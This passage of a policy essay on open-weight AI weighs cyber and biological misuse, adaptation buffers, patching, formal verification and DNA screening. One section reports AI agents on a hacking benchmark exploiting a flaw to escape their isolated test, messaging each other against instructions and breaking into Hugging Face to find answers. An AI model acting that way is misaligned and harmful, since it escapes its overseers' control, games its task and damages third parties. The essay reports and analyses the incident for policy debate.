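Resilience is a particularly awkward factor because a model that is acceptable for a society with good defences can be unacceptable for one without them, and a developer can't publish weights only in countries that are ready. Even within a country, banks may be able to cope with attackers who use Kimi K3.1 Pro while dental practices can't. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by whether dental practices could cope, but the framework doesn't clearly require this.

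### Does restriction only move the danger?

*The Open Weight Paradox* warns that restrictions push users towards unmonitored computers. It also argues that open weights are the wrong target, because people can alter closed models too.

In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service. They needed as few as ten harmful examples and spent less than $0.20. If customers can do this to a closed model, a ban on open weights would not stop people from weakening a model's refusals through fine-tuning.

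A closed model that a customer has fine-tuned stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can inspect the training examples, test the result and watch how the customer uses it. Tse and colleagues concede that hosted fine-tuning can override safeguards, but point out that a provider can limit or revoke access when someone abuses it. A clever customer may disguise harmful examples, so some will get through, but the provider can then change its checks or stop offering fine-tuning. Moonshot can't do any of this for the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded.

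Qi and colleagues' experiment shows that closed models aren't automatically safe, but not that they're as hard to control as open ones.

The argument that limits drive users elsewhere is better, but it supports offering good alternatives alongside limits rather than rejecting limits altogether, which is a milder conclusion than the title of *The Open Weight Paradox* suggests. The paper distinguishes limits that leave people with no good alternative from limits that come with a supervised one, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. It predicts that the second kind would keep more users where someone can check what they're doing. People who specifically want to avoid supervision would still leave.

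### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, closed models attacked the company at the centre of the open-model world. The company and those responsible for the attack have both published accounts of it, and supporters and opponents of open weights have both cited the incident as evidence.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents working on those tasks rarely gave up.

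The agents looked for a way to cheat instead. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet, and left messages for one another even though they were supposed to be working separately. They then guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and spread through several of its systems.

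The main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Most agents already had the right answer to their task by then. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI found that the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, the company wanted AI agents to interpret a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

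Hugging Face's staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open model, on the company's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It had lost some internal data, but found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the public models on its site.

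At that point Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI linked the two the next day and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI later said that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the people who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood how serious this was.

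### Lessons from the attack

The incident is good evidence that security teams need models that will work with malicious material. A filter can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker by attack commands alone. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The problem he describes was real, even though his business depends on open models.

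It's weaker evidence that those models have to be open. A closed developer can lift its filters for vetted defenders, and after the attack OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for doing so (OpenAI, 2026). If Hugging Face had already been in the programme, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to read the log. But Hugging Face is a famous company that OpenAI had just harmed, and a small firm may wait longer for approval. An outside model would also still have received the stolen credentials.

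GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, even though it trailed the best closed models by at least four months in AISI's hacking tests. So the case also doesn't show that defenders need the very best models to have public weights. A danger threshold set above GLM-5.2's level would not have affected the investigation.

The models that attacked were closed, so the attack was a weak test of Amodei's argument that open models are harder to control, although Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes it as a live test. If anything, the attack showed that keeping weights private doesn't prevent a disaster when the developer loses control of its own experiment.

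But OpenAI was still able to deactivate the research model, encrypt its weights and restrict researchers' access to them. Nobody could have done this if a model with those abilities had been public. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that other developers' models, including open ones, would soon reach comparable abilities.

The incident provides very little evidence about how malicious people use open models, because no malicious person was involved. It also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to start running a large model during an emergency, which most hacking victims lack.

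Hugging Face was more careful than many people who cited it. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### If only the United States held back

If Congress banned American companies from releasing the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability, the ban would mostly affect companies whose open models have trailed the Chinese ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their strongest models closed. An attacker who couldn't download the next American model would download Kimi K3.1 Pro or its successor. The ban also wouldn't have kept a DeepSeek model from whoever attacked the South Korean banks.

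A ban would delay attackers only if an American company wanted to publish a model better than any Chinese open model. The delay would last until Chinese developers caught up. At the current pace, that would take roughly four to seven months for a model as capable as the best closed models, and less for a weaker one.

The House Homeland Security Committee says it's no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as hacking. Its main example is GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Since five months is close to six, the example suggests that the gap has stayed about the same, but that the abilities Chinese models gain after that delay have become more dangerous.

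Whether a few extra months are worth having depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose a new hacking ability would cause 100 extra break-ins if attackers got it on the day the first closed model had it. Open models already take five months to catch up, and a limit adds another four. If defenders prevent 20% of the remaining break-ins each month, the limit reduces the damage from about 33 break-ins to 13:

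100 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 33

100 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 13

If defenders are slow and prevent only 2% a month, the same four-month delay reduces the damage from about 90 break-ins to 83. The delay also helps little if defenders are very fast, because they will have fixed nearly everything within the first five months. These numbers are invented, but they show that a delay helps most when defenders are working steadily and haven't finished. It helps only if defenders can use the closed model during the delay.

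A lasting limit on open releases would give defenders this extra time with each new generation of models, so it could help more than a single four-month delay would. But if a foreign developer released an equally capable open model, the delay for that generation would end.

If American companies stopped publishing good open models, businesses that want one would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one, as many already do. The House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

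The best argument for acting alone is that some country has to act first. The United States would find it hard to ask China to stop its companies from publishing dangerous models while American companies were free to publish theirs. A temporary limit could make that request more credible, especially as Chinese officials have reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models anyway. If China refused, the United States could lift the limit and would have lost little except some business. A limit is therefore worth trying as a negotiating step, though it probably wouldn't make people much safer in the meantime.

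### The American debate in 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This was reasonable at the time, since Meta had just run a trial in which its best open model didn't make people significantly better at hacking.

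The question became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the attack. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued on 20 July that safeguards had hindered Hugging Face's defence, and that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models would do only made America less competitive. No one outside OpenAI knew until the next day that the attacking models were American.

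Three days later, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power could work on OpenAI's research model, but not on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The industry letter followed on 24 July. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since altered versions are hard to trace or undo. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

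A company's position on open models often matches its business. Axios points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Sacks, suspect the two companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors. The letter appeared two days after that article, and OpenAI and Google soon signed it despite selling mostly closed models. Anthropic didn't sign. Commercial interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

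Amodei then set out Anthropic's position. He thinks open models, wherever they come from, may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks. But he opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would rather stop China from getting powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

His point about businesses is right, and it applies to much of the debate in Congress. The November report of the two House committees compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. A company that builds its products on a Chinese model may have trouble removing it. But that is a concern about dependence on China, and a rule against businesses using a Chinese model would not stop a blackmailer from downloading it.

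The first recommendation in the House Homeland Security Committee's report is to build an American alternative. A House subcommittee had already passed a bill on 1 September by Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) that directs the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights, a term that usually means legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. On 2 December a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026).

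Congress therefore seems more likely to encourage American open models than to limit them. This would reduce dependence on China, and an American model no better than the Chinese ones would add little to what attackers can already get. But if the policy produced the world's best open model, it would also give attackers a better tool than the Chinese models.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters and opponents of limits mostly agree that nobody can recall published weights and that open models are useful, but they disagree about several things that better evidence could settle.

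One open question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable open model. Supporters of openness expect defenders to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The Hugging Face investigation fits that view and the South Korean bank attacks fit the opposite one, but two cases are too few to settle the question. A better test would track whether break-ins at ordinary companies rise after each major open release, and how quickly those companies fix the flaws that the new model can exploit.

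Another question is whether closed developers can serve defenders well enough. A small security team that could get an unfiltered closed model within an hour of an attack would have much less need for an open one, but the argument for openness gets stronger if approval takes weeks. Developers could publish how long approval takes and how many applicants they reject.

The two sides also guess differently about whether Chinese companies would publish whatever they can build or stop at some level of danger. Limits look pointless to people who expect these companies to publish everything. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Z.AI helped write a framework under which developers should suspend some releases, so Chinese developers accept that some abilities shouldn't be public. But neither company is known to have permanently withheld a leading model's weights because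 the model was too dangerous.

The answer may also differ between hacking and biology. A company under attack can use a model's hacking skills to defend itself within hours, as Hugging Face did. Knowing more about dangerous viruses doesn't help a hospital as quickly, because a vaccine still has to go through trials and manufacturing. If that difference is as large as it looks, an open model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would help attackers far more than defenders.

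## What can defenders do if capable models spread anyway?

Defenders can use the months before a dangerous ability reaches open models to repair software, tighten the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. In 2026 about 50 organisations used early access to Anthropic's strongest model to find thousands of serious flaws in important software. But by November, developers were known to have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported in free software, and open models had nearly caught up. Most pandemic defences take much longer to build than the four to seven months by which open models lag behind.

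### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between the strongest models and those available to everyone. While the gap lasts, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

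Toner argues that keeping a particular ability away from criminals gets harder every year. A government that only wants to track the most advanced models can watch the few companies with the largest data centres. But stopping anyone from getting a model that can help a novice break into a power grid means watching more and more people as such models get cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

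She accepts some limits. She is glad that companies keep their newest models private for a while, because short delays lengthen the buffer. She also supports trials that measure how much models help people with biology, because earlier warning lengthens the buffer too.

According to Toner, the buffer period in biology began some time ago. She quotes OpenAI's February 2025 safety document for Deep Research, a research agent, which described the company's models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That was 22 months ago. If open models followed within a year, the buffer period is already over, and the main protection left is that novices still struggle with laboratory work.

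### Stopping harm after a model has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Somebody develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three and so can work whether the attacker uses Kimi, Claude or no AI.

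Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards:

| | Extortion of a hospital | Release of a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Police cooperation across borders | DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders |
| Defence | Security updates and a second login step | Masks and other protective equipment |
| Remedy | Backups and a plan for reopening | Early detection, treatments and vaccines |

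A hospital needs several of these defenses because each fails against some attacks. Backups, for example, help against an attacker who locks the patient records but not against one who threatens to publish them.

Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, in which countries cut their emissions and also adapt to the climate change that happens anyway. They cite an estimate that 27% of spending on climate change goes to adaptation.

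### Resilience or non-proliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, want resilience to be the main defence. They proposed this in *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider non-proliferation, or trying to stop capable models from spreading, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. To keep the controls working, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

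Evidence from older security tools suggests that defenders can benefit more than attackers from tools available to both. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. They have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because the people who make software have better access to it than attackers do.

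This comparison is imperfect. A fuzzer can find a crash, but a person traditionally had to turn the crash into an attack, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change won't be smooth by default, and point out that for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

Kapoor and Narayanan convincingly explain why governments haven't done more to build resilience. It needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. They count it as an advantage that resilience places no burden on AI companies, but that burden will often fall on hospitals, schools and volunteer programmers who had no part in building the models.

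### Early access to the strongest models

In April 2026, instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

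Anthropic has an interest in making its model look useful, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. The Firefox figure is the most persuasive because Mozilla also fixed the flaws.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to these projects, and their developers had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

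The backlog of unfixed flaws then grew. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects by 2 November, of which 629 (12%) were known to be fixed. The total includes less serious flaws, and Anthropic probably misses some fixes that developers make quietly. Even if developers had made all 629 fixes in the previous six months, clearing the rest at that rate would take another three and a half years. Anthropic's models had also flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of these and found that about 94% were real.

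By late August anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. An attacker would still have to find the unrepaired flaws, but Mythos Preview had already shown that a model could find them.

Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times as many as open-source developers were known to have fixed by November, even though Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview. The shortage is therefore mostly of people to check and repair code. Paying open-source developers would probably do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws in their code.

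### Patching quickly without breaking things

A patch doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the developer 90 days to patch it before they publish the details. If the developer meets that deadline, the researchers wait until about 45 days after the patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched on the last possible day would become public after about 135 days, or four and a half months. That is longer than the shortest estimate of the lag, and many users take more than 45 days to update.

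Anthropic advises developers to release patches faster and network managers to install them faster. This is difficult because patches sometimes break the systems they are supposed to protect.

For three days in November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lacked reliable use of the internal network that carries its classified communications, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches to PHP, a common programming language, and said some systems hadn't "come back up when you patch them as expected". The agency sent most employees home on the first day. On the second, it was still staggering arrivals so that simultaneous logins wouldn't overload the network, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026).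 Sources told Matishak that the agency's intelligence work continued.

Nobody has said publicly whether AI or a person found the PHP flaw, so the outage may have had nothing to do with AI. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that AI is uncovering new flaws that companies rush to patch, and that rushing can cause other failures. If the NSA can't always patch safely, a school district with two technicians will have more trouble.

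A faulty update can also cause a much bigger accident. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Defenders can catch many of these problems by installing an update on a few computers first, which may take only a day or two. That delay is a small part of a four-month warning, but it matters more once a patch is public, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixed.

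### Software with a proof

Formal proofs can rule out whole classes of software flaws, including ones nobody has discovered, whereas a patch removes one known flaw. Engineers specify exactly what a program must never do, then prove that no input can make it do that. A small trusted program checks every step of the proof. If the proof is correct, even a more capable model can't help an attacker find an input that causes the forbidden behavior, because none exists.

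Such proofs used to be impractical for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (reusable code). Anthropic did this work with the start-up Theorem.

The project started from 239 existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test shows only that a program survived the inputs someone tried, so Claude set out to prove that the program would survive every input up to 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude also repaired bugs it found along the way. The work took a few weeks, so it would fit easily within even a four-month lag.

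The guarantee is narrow, though. It covers programs compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that few phones or office computers use, and it assumes a simplified version of the Linux operating system. The programs also do only one thing at a time, unlike much real software. Some of the proofs Claude attempted failed, and the libraries may contain other kinds of bugs.

Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs, partly because a proof covers only the property someone thought to write down. A program proven never to crash can still let in the wrong person. The zero-day exploit that Google found in criminal hands in 2026 relied on a mistake in a program's login rules, and a proof that the program couldn't crash wouldn't have prevented it.

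The proofs are also enormous. Keles puts the Anthropic project at a billion lines of proof code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying small, widely used programs (under 200,000 lines) as the less risky of two approaches, though it would still take a lot of resources and a definite plan for getting the verified code adopted. The paper also calls for measures that work on larger programs and shorter timescales.

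### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code would normally have to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. Many of these companies compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks can stop an attacker no matter which model they used, because a model can't supply the DNA.

The evidence on how well screening DNA orders works is mixed. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many AI-designed variants of toxic proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Suppliers can therefore improve their software within months once they know about a weakness. Suppliers that screen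 carelessly or not at all are harder to reach, and an attacker needs only one of them.

Rules take longer to put in place than software. President Biden ordered the US government to write screening standards in October 2023. Officials published them in April 2024, and they were due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision. Even without the revision, the first obligations would have come 18 months after the order, and they applied only to buyers with federal research money. Open models would have had time to catch up with a closed model at least twice in that period.

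### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

Disease surveillance can work well when it is already in place. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health authorities offered children an extra vaccine dose that summer. Nobody in the city is known to have been paralysed. But Britain already had the sewage tests and the vaccine. A new virus could spread for weeks before anyone recognised it, and there would be no vaccine to offer.

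The first COVID-19 vaccine reached the British public eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. Governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. If cases doubled every five days and nobody changed their behaviour, 100 days would allow 20 doublings:

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million cases from each original one

People would change their behaviour in an outbreak, but masks and other protective equipment would still matter a great deal. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, and it works without anyone knowing which virus is in the air. Masks are less effective if they fit badly or people won't wear them.

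Masks can be stored for years, so a government can buy them long before it needs them. At the start of 2020, the United States had about 12 million N95 masks in its national stockpile, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. At a dollar each, the missing masks would cost about $3.5 billion. Seven months might be enough to buy a useful share of them when there is no outbreak, but not after one has started and other countries are ordering too.

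Toner lists similar measures and adds drugs that work against many viruses, but she stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity. Most of these measures would be worth having against natural pandemics anyway, so governments don't need to settle how dangerous open models are before starting on them.

### When attack stays easier than defence

The most serious objection to relying on preparation is that some attacks may stay easier than defence however much warning there is. An attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Suppose an organisation's software has 100 flaws, and an attacker with a good open model has a 30% chance of finding and exploiting each. Fixing most of them does surprisingly little:

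| Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 90 | 10 | 97% |
| 95 | 5 | 83% |
| 99 | 1 | 30% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The last few repairs provide nearly all the protection. If real software is anything like this, a defender who has fixed 12% of the known flaws when the buffer ends has gained almost nothing against a determined attacker. The table makes defence look worse than it is, because an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence and someone may notice the first break-in. Defenders therefore have good reason to invest in a second login step, careful activity records and networks divided into separate parts, which help even when a patch is late.

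In the long run, defenders may have the advantage in software security. A program has a limited number of flaws, and its developer can search for them before release with the same models attackers use. Anthropic expects hacking to become much rarer eventually, but thinks the period in which models find flaws faster than people can repair them will be risky.

Defenders have no such prospect in biology, because nobody can immunise people against every possible virus in advance. Other harms have no technical defence at all. For example, no software update can stop an offender from making abuse images of a child on a home computer. Police can arrest the offender and websites can remove the images, but only after the victim has been harmed.

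Toner admits that the buffer could also be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, giving defenders no warning. If AI advanced fast enough to create several new threats at once, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances".

### The organisations that adapt last

Any warning helps well-funded organisations first. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and should get the AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have. They also suggest paying outside experts to find flaws in these organisations' systems.

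Hospitals have been disrupted before by an attack on a flaw that already had a patch. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. The infected organisations hadn't installed the patch or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it automatically.

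Two months' warning was enough for the organisations that kept their computers up to date. The others had a patch available but needed staff to install it, money to replace old machines, or permission to switch off equipment that patients were using. A better AI model can't provide most of those things.

Small organisations can avoid some of the work of installing security fixes by using software that updates itself or runs on the supplier's computers. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, for instance, a dental practice gets the repair without needing to know about the flaw. Giving large software companies early access to capable models therefore also helps the people who use their software. But it is risky for millions of computers to depend on one supplier's updates, as they did in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed them.

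Automatic updates don't help with equipment that no longer receives them. A hospital scanner can stay in use for ten years or more, sometimes long after its security updates have stopped. A hospital probably couldn't replace such a scanner within seven months, but it could at least disconnect it from the internet.
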